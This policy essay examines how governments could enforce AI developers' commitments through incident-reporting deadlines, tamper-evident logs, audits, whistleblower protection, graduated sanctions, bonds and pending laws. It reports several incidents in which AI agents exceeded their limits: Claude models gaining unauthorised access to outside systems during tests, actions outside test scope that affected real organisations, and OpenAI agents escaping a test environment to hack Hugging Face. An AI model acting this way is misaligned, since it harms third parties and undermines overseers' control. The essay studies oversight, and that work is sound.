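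Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic said the known cases had "minimal real-world impact", and that it had notified each agency and briefed the White House.

No regulator or court has found that these actions breached a condition. Anthropic's promise to report malicious activity would probably not cover the police tip, because no criminal was misusing Claude. Governments that want to hear about such events need a separate condition requiring developers to report what their own systems do by accident.

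More serious cases had gone unnoticed for longer. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' actions and reported three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across them in August while gathering files for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and found a fourth incident, which had happened in January.

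All four incidents happened during security tests in which Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet. Anthropic had a record of the January incident for about seven months before it knew the incident had happened.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic had not missed many more of that kind, although Claude might overlook the same things when it reviews transcripts as when it produces them.

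### When the reporting clock starts

Many reporting deadlines start when a company discovers an incident. If Anthropic discovered the police tip in early October, it could have met a 72-hour deadline of this kind, despite the 81 days. Such a deadline also gives companies a reason not to look for incidents. Doctronic's contract has a similar weakness. It requires the company to report any harm of which it "becomes aware", but sets no deadline and does not explicitly require the company to look for harm.

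Developers therefore need a deadline for searching as well as one for reporting. For example, a developer could have 14 days to search the records of any test in which a model might have reached the internet, and then 72 hours to report what it finds.

An auditor could test how well a developer searches its records for incidents by planting fake ones. If the developer found 40 out of 50, its detection rate for that kind of incident would be about 80%. Real incidents may be harder to recognise than planted ones, so the true rate could be lower, but regulators would still have a measured estimate.

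Detection may also become harder, because several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, according to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

### Evidence from outside the company's reports

Logs are useful only if the company cannot secretly rewrite them. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a code calculated from its own contents and the previous entry's code. The company sends the latest code to a regulator every day. If someone later changes an old entry, the recalculated codes no longer match the ones the regulator holds.

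This protects the log's entries but cannot reveal what the company never recorded. An unexplained gap should therefore count as a breach, as it should in agreements over NHS data.

Outside auditors can look for gaps, but how useful an audit is depends on what they are allowed to see. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published Anthropic's assessment of the risk that its models would act against their developers' intentions, together with an independent review by METR. Reviewers can find bad reasoning in a company's report this way, but to find an incident that the company left out, they need to choose for themselves which records to examine from the company's systems.

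Preparing for an audit can also help a company find problems before the auditors arrive. Anthropic found its missing transcripts because it had to prepare files for METR. However, a company that selects and pays its own auditor may prefer a lenient one, so the government should choose the auditor or at least approve the company's choice.

Government testers see the model directly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that when Britain's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5, the model took actions outside the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, and these actions affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately switched on internet access, which was its standard practice for such tests, but it has since changed that practice. The model also ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release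 models.

The institute found this behaviour because it was common, occurring in 21% of runs. If it had occurred at a rate of 1%, the institute would have had only a 35% chance of seeing it in 43 runs. Testing a model also reveals little about how its developer behaves, such as whether staff report attacks on time or guard the model weights properly. Federal testing before release has the same limits.

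Employees can fill some of these gaps because they hear about decisions that are never logged. A whistleblower revealed OpenAI's rushed tests of GPT-4o, and any of the Cruise employees who knew about the dragging could have told the DMV.

Employees who know of a breach have good reasons to stay silent, since they may lose their jobs, company shares and future work in the industry if they speak up. A pilot condition could ban retaliation, cancel any confidentiality agreement that prevents staff from talking to the regulator, and name an official to receive reports in confidence. Even protected employees may know only part of what happened or misunderstand it, so officials should use a tip to decide which records to examine, and examine them before ruling that the developer broke a condition.

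### Secrecy, security and cost

AI developers can reasonably object that a detailed outside audit could reveal trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic partly addresses this problem by removing some text from the public version of a risk report, giving the full text to some outside reviewers, and asking them whether the cuts are appropriate (Anthropic). Governments could require the same for audits and choose the reviewers. The public would still need to know which conditions the auditor tested, when, and whether the company met them, none of which would help a competitor much.

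Openness can also create security risks. In its October report, Anthropic did not name the affected organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That risk is a good reason to withhold names until the organisations have fixed the flaws, but not to withhold how many incidents there were, when they happened or when the company found them.

Auditors could leak information or become targets for thieves. Developers can reduce this risk by having auditors work on the company's computers without being able to copy model weights. Most checks of whether a company reported on time don't require access to the weights. Auditors may still see private conversations between users and the model, so the company should first remove identifying details wherever the check allows.

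The time needed to check for breaches depends on the method. If a person took ten minutes to review each decision, a sample of 300 would take 50 hours, however many decisions the system had made. At a minute each, reading all 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic flagged would take about 153,000 hours, or more than 75 years of full-time work. Developers will have to use AI for searches on that scale.

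People could check a random sample of the transcripts the AI cleared, but this would reveal only its common mistakes. With four serious incidents among 481 million transcripts, a random sample of 300 would have roughly a one in 400,000 chance of including any. Planted incidents are a better test for rare events, and a few dozen would cost a large developer very little.

Cost is a better objection for small companies. Nolla's service starts at $4.99 a month. If a physician charged $10 to review a prescription, each review would cost about two months of a patient's fees at that rate, and reviewing every prescription indefinitely could make the service unaffordable. Reviewing only the first 500 would cost about $5,000, a modest price for evidence that the system is safe enough for lighter checks.

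## Penalties and legal force for frontier AI commitments

Officials who can prove a breach still need a penalty they are willing to use. The harshest penalty is usually withdrawing the system, which can hurt the people who rely on it more than it hurts the firm.

Suppose a state benefits agency pays an AI developer $12 million a year for a model that reads applications and recommends whether to approve them. The agency receives 10,000 applications a week, and its staff could handle only 2,000 without the model. Suspending the model would leave another 8,000 households waiting each week. The developer knows that the agency is very unlikely to switch the model off because a safety report is late.

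A smaller penalty can be a stronger deterrent if officials are more likely to impose it. If a suspension would cost the developer $10 million but officials would impose it only 1% of the time, its expected cost is $100,000. A $500,000 charge that they would impose 80% of the time has an expected cost of $400,000.

### Graduated sanctions

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite set out the best-known version of graduated sanctions as a pyramid. Regulators start at the base with persuasion and warnings, which are enough for most firms. If a firm does not respond, they move up to fines, then suspension, and finally loss of its licence. They move back down when the firm cooperates. The mild steps work partly because the firm knows what will follow if it ignores them.

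California's power to limit robotaxi fleets works in a similar way. The table shows a possible series for the benefits agency.

| Step | Example of a trigger | Restriction | How the developer gets it lifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | A report arrives late | None, but the agency publishes the warning | File the report within ten days |
| Narrower uses | Reviewers find too many errors in disability claims | The model stops handling those claims | Pass 300 test claims without a serious error |
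| Capped volume | Errors appear in every type of claim | 8,000 applications a week | An independent checker confirms the fix |
| Suspension | The developer falsifies a report, or the model causes serious harm | No applications for 30 days, renewable on a new written finding | Pass a full audit |
| Exclusion from contracts | The developer falsifies a second report | No new state contracts for up to three years | Wait, or show new management and a clean audit |

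The cap is 8,000 because staff can handle the other 2,000 applications themselves. No household waits longer, but the developer loses a fifth of its income if the agency pays for each application.

The agency can impose the middle steps itself by sending the model fewer applications. A national regulator needs the developer's help to restrict a model for everyone, and even then a partial limit may not be technically possible, as with Anthropic's two models in June 2026. A House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to be able to slow down or suspend their systems as well as shut them down, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). None of these measures works on a model whose weights the developer has published, so governments would have to rely on fines and exclusion from contracts.

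If the agency starts with a warning, a calculating firm may decide it can breach its conditions once without penalty, and some breaches are too dangerous for only a warning. The agency should therefore go straight to suspension when a developer hides something or causes serious harm.

Officials may also never go further than the warning, as the mild treatment of NHS data recipients suggests. The contract could make escalation the default. For example, a second late report within six months would trigger the next step unless a named official published reasons for not taking it.

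### Bonds, damages and clawbacks

Financial penalties do not interrupt the service, so officials have less reason to fear using them. An agency can write four kinds of financial penalty into a contract.

| Tool | How it works | Who decides first | How the firm contests it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance bond | A bank or insurer guarantees a sum in advance and pays it to the agency after a breach | The agency, or a checker named in the contract | Asks a court to block the payment or return the money |
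| Agreed damages | The contract sets a price for each failure, which the agency deducts from the next bill | The agency | Denies the failure, or argues that the price is an unlawful penalty |
| Clawback | The firm repays money it has already received | The agency, usually after an audit | Refuses to pay, so that the agency has to sue |
| Payment on proof of compliance | The agency withholds part of the price until the firm proves that it complied | An independent checker | Sues for the unpaid amount |

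It matters a great deal who holds the money during a dispute, because a firm facing a clawback can keep it for years while its lawyers argue. Clawbacks are still useful for breaches discovered late. Anthropic took about seven months to discover one of its models' hacking incidents, and a short pilot could have ended by then.

Paying only on proof of compliance suits reporting conditions best, because it makes the firm responsible for the evidence. If logs are missing, the agency withholds payment without having to show what happened during the gap. But withheld payments can strain a small firm, so the checker also needs a deadline for reviewing the evidence.

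Firms also need a quick way to challenge a wrong decision. In federal contracts, a contracting officer decides disputes first. The firm can then appeal to a specialised board within 90 days or sue within 12 months.

A bond does little good if officials are afraid to claim it. New York held a $75 million bond from CityBridge and still gave the company easier terms. A contract can reduce this problem by requiring the issuing bank to pay as soon as an independent checker certifies a breach, and by allowing a fast appeal to an arbitrator.

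### Sizing a bond

Suppose the benefits agency requires a trained person to review every refusal the model recommends before the household receives it, and the developer pays the reviewers. With 60,000 recommended refusals a year at $20 per review, the developer could save $1.2 million a year by faking every review.

The agency estimates that its auditors would discover the fraud 50% of the time, and that 80% of those findings would survive an appeal. The developer's chance of losing the bond is therefore 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. To deter a firm that cares only about its average profit, the bond must be larger than the gain divided by that chance:

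$1.2 million ÷ 0.4 = $3 million

The answer is only as good as the estimate of detection.

| Chance that auditors discover the breach | Chance of losing the bond | Smallest bond that deters |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | $1.9 million |
| 50% | 40% | $3 million |
| 30% | 24% | $5 million |
| 10% | 8% | $15 million |

A cautious agency would set the bond at $5 million, which would deter the developer even if auditors caught only three in ten such frauds. The developer would also lose money if the agency suspended the model, but the agency should not reduce the bond for that reason, because it might not dare to order a suspension. Faking only a tenth of the reviews would save the developer $120,000, and the bond would deter that too if the chance of losing it were above 2.4%.

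Better audits make the bond cheaper. Raising detection from 10% to 50% cuts the required bond from $15 million to $3 million. If a bank charges 2% a year for its guarantee, the annual fee falls from $300,000 to $60,000. The agency will probably pay that fee through a higher price, so it could spend up to $240,000 a year on better audits and be no worse off.

A fixed bond could shut small firms out of the market. The agency can avoid much of this by raising the bond in stages as the pilot expands. If the pilot starts with a tenth of the applications, the developer can gain only a tenth as much from cheating, so a $500,000 bond gives the same protection as the full bond would at full scale.

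Contract law may limit the size of the forfeit, because American courts generally refuse to enforce agreed damages far above the loss the two sides could reasonably have expected. If the agency's likely loss from the fake reviews was $2 million, a judge might treat a $5 million forfeit as a penalty and refuse to enforce it. The forfeit needed for deterrence depends on the firm's gain, which can differ widely from the agency's loss that courts consider. A legislature can solve this by authorising larger forfeits in a statute.

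### Six legal routes

Existing laws can also give force to developers' commitments. The table draws on the penalty section of SB 53, California's law on frontier AI (California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*), and on Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. The Florida figure comes from PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

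| Route | Trigger | Maximum penalty | Enforcer | Cases against frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Breaking a term | Agreed sums or proven losses, and termination | The agency | None known |
| False Claims Act | Knowingly billing the federal government under false pretences | Three times the loss, plus up to $28,619 per claim (2025 figure) | Justice Department or a whistleblower | None known |
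| Consumer-deception law | Misleading the public | Varies; $10,000 per violation in Florida | State attorneys general, Federal Trade Commission | States are suing OpenAI |
| SB 53, California | Missing or false documents, an unreported incident, or breaking the firm's own safety framework | $1 million per violation | State attorney general | None known |
| RAISE Act, New York | Missed reports or false statements | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | State attorney general | None; starts 1 January 2027 |
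| EU AI Act | Breaking the duties for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | No fine known |

**The False Claims Act** covers only claims for government money, so a company cannot violate it just by breaking a White House pledge. But if a federal contract made the pledge a condition of payment, a company that billed the government while hiding a breach could be making a false claim. Employees can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of what it recovers, which gives them a reason to report breaches. In 2019 Cisco paid $8.6 million to settle a whistleblower's case over insecure video-surveillance software it had sold to government agencies.

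The broken condition must also have mattered to the government's decision to pay. If officials learn of a breach and keep paying, the company can cite the payments as evidence that the condition was unimportant. Lax enforcement can therefore weaken a later court case and encourage further breaches.

**Consumer-deception law** can expose a company to a lawsuit over a public pledge if it misled people about what it was doing. The largest test so far follows a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading the public about its safeguards. At least eight other states were already suing over harm from ChatGPT, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

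The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack over about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI did not follow its internal policies and that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations, so they do not count as a breach.

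Bonta wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. But because a firm won't always be caught, one that expects to lose only its profits when it is caught still comes out ahead on average, so the state also needs to impose a penalty.

Lawsuits for deception may encourage AI developers to make vaguer pledges, because a company that promises nothing specific is harder to accuse. Laws that require developers to publish their safety rules reduce that incentive.

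SB 53 makes it a violation for a large developer to break its own published framework. A commitment to test a model before release therefore gains legal force once the developer writes it into that framework. But the developer decides what to write. The California Assembly noted in its analysis that the bill prescribes no particular standards for the content of these documents. A developer can also weaken a commitment before it becomes inconvenient, if it publishes the change and its reasons.

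Under SB 53, a developer's loss of control over a model counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. This excludes the near misses from which regulators could learn the most. California officials said the Hugging Face hack did not meet the threshold for reporting, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

The RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a qualifying safety incident. Before the act took effect, New York cut its maximum penalties, which had been $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Both states' duties for large developers apply above $500 million in yearly revenue. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company at that threshold, and less for a larger one. New York's new oversight office can also write detailed rules,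 according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and these may matter more than the fines.

The EU AI Act has the strongest penalty for a large company. A developer with €10 billion in turnover could face a €300 million fine. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not impose fines for breaking them until August 2026, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence of whether developers complied. The Commission can also order a model off the European market, and companies can challenge its fines in the EU's courts.

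California has also obtained binding commitments without a new law. When Attorney General Rob Bonta's office cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, the company signed an agreement that included an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites Politico. The agreement resembles a permit because OpenAI needed approval that the state could refuse.

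State AI laws may not last. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's AI law, and the Commerce Department was due to identify other "onerous" state laws (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026).

### Punishing firms that comply

An official who can punish a firm that kept its conditions does as much damage as one who cannot punish a firm that broke them. Becker's formula sets the gain from a breach, G, against the expected penalty, p × F. If officials sometimes punish firms that comply, a firm has a reason to keep a condition only when:

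(p − w) × F > G

Here, w is the chance of punishment without a breach.

In the benefits pilot, a $5 million bond and a 40% chance of punishment make a breach cost $2 million on average, well above the $1.2 million gain. But if officials are so unpredictable that the developer has a 20% chance of losing the bond even when it complies, a breach adds only $1 million to its expected losses, which is less than it gains. Raising w, the chance of wrongful punishment, from 0% to 20% has the same effect as halving the chance of detection.

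The Commerce Department can bring back controls on Anthropic's models whenever "circumstances change," which creates this problem. Punishment for criticism also creates it. A federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic in this way, although an appeals court upheld a related decision.

Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that large companies may prefer this kind of discretion. The June order on early access does not define the "trusted partners" who receive new models first, so a company with good access to officials could gain an advantage over smaller rivals.

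Unpredictable decisions also hurt customers. In an August letter from the Office of Sen. Schiff (2026), five senators warned that businesses and allied governments may turn to Chinese models if Washington can cut off American ones without notice. They wrote that one Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the June shutdown. That is weak evidence of lost customers, but the worry is reasonable for any hospital or bank that must plan years ahead. The senators asked for published criteria, a way for companies to present evidence, and an appeals process.

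### Bills before Congress

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, comes closest to meeting those requests. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains how the government could restrict a model under the bill:

1. The Commerce Secretary makes a preliminary decision that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. In most cases the developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem.
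2. A provisional order can then restrict the model for up to 45 days.
3. A final order needs a written finding and lasts up to 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only with a new finding.
4. Each order must state its reasons and what the developer has to do to end it.
5. The developer can ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court.

Under the bill, a developer that ignored an order could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day, so a 30-day violation could cost $300 million. Ordinary failures, such as not reporting an incident, would carry fines of up to $1 million a day. Unlike SB 53, the bill would also count loss of control as a reportable incident even if nobody was hurt.

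The deadlines and the burden of proof are the bill's best features. An order would expire if the Secretary could not support it with evidence. Federal officials could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through this procedure, so they could not avoid the hearing by using another law.

Other parts of the bill are weaker:

- **Who pays the checker:** the largest developers would have to hire an independent organisation to assess their safety. The government would license these organisations, but each developer would choose and pay its own.
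- **Which models it covers:** the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to models that developers train with more than a set amount of computing power. Officials could raise that threshold but not lower it, even if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less.
- **State laws:** the bill would override much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, calls this a bold bet, because the federal replacement might not survive in court.
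- **Whistleblowers:** the same commentary points out that the bill has no protection for employees who report problems.

Congress also has broader proposals. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous model. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to submit their most powerful models for government testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A violation would cost at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

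None of these ideas is close to becoming law. House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### The case against licensing

A licensing law would forbid a developer to release a powerful model without the government's approval. Its critics have several good arguments. Reviews could delay useful products, including tools that find and repair security flaws. Large companies could handle the paperwork more easily than new ones, so licensing might protect the companies it was meant to restrain. A president could also use the power to approve models as a political weapon.

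Licensing also faces legal obstacles. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) support it but conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law, because courts are unlikely to let an agency claim so much power without one. They think a well-designed system would probably survive a free-speech challenge. They are more worried that normal rulemaking is too slow for AI. The FRONTIER Act, for example, gives officials 180 days to write its main rules, and developers could release several new models in that time.

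The strongest reply is that some harm cannot be undone, so requiring approval in advance is much easier to justify for publishing the weights of a very dangerous model than for an ordinary commercial launch.

For most models, a law could make commitments binding without a licence. Developers would have to publish specific commitments and submit to audits, and officials could restrict a model temporarily if they could justify it to a judge. The Center for American Progress supports a similar temporary power, with compulsory disclosure, court review and possibly a right for Congress to overrule the president. Officials would catch some problems later than they would under licensing, but they would have less opportunity to hold back a model for political reasons.

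### Fallback suppliers and exit plans

A legal power to suspend a model is hard to use if the public has no replacement for that model. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raised this concern about organisations that build their work around a model the government might shut down. NHS England will need about 18 months to choose Palantir's replacement, so agencies should plan their exit before they sign a contract.

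The benefits agency could write five requirements into its plan:

- It owns the instructions, test cases and logs, in a format that another supplier can use.
- A second developer's model handles 5% of applications throughout the pilot.
- The second developer must be able to take 6,000 applications a week within seven days of a request.
- The agency keeps enough trained staff to process 2,000 applications a week by hand.
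- Twice a year, it switches off the main model for a day to check that the plan works.

Without a fallback, a four-week suspension would leave 32,000 households waiting. With this plan, the backlog would grow by up to 8,000 in the first week and by 2,000 in each of the next three, for a total of about 14,000. Staff could handle the most urgent cases first. The suspension would still hurt, but officials could defend it after a serious breach.

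At the same price per application, the second developer's share would cost about $600,000 a year. Most of this would pay for work that the main developer would otherwise have done, though the agency would pay extra for the second developer to keep capacity in reserve. Two models may also treat the same application differently, so the agency needs to compare their decisions during the pilot rather than discover the differences in an emergency.

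The fallback must also be independent. If the second supplier's product runs on the first developer's model, a suspension would stop both products. The agency should ask each supplier which model and cloud service it uses and require notice before either changes.
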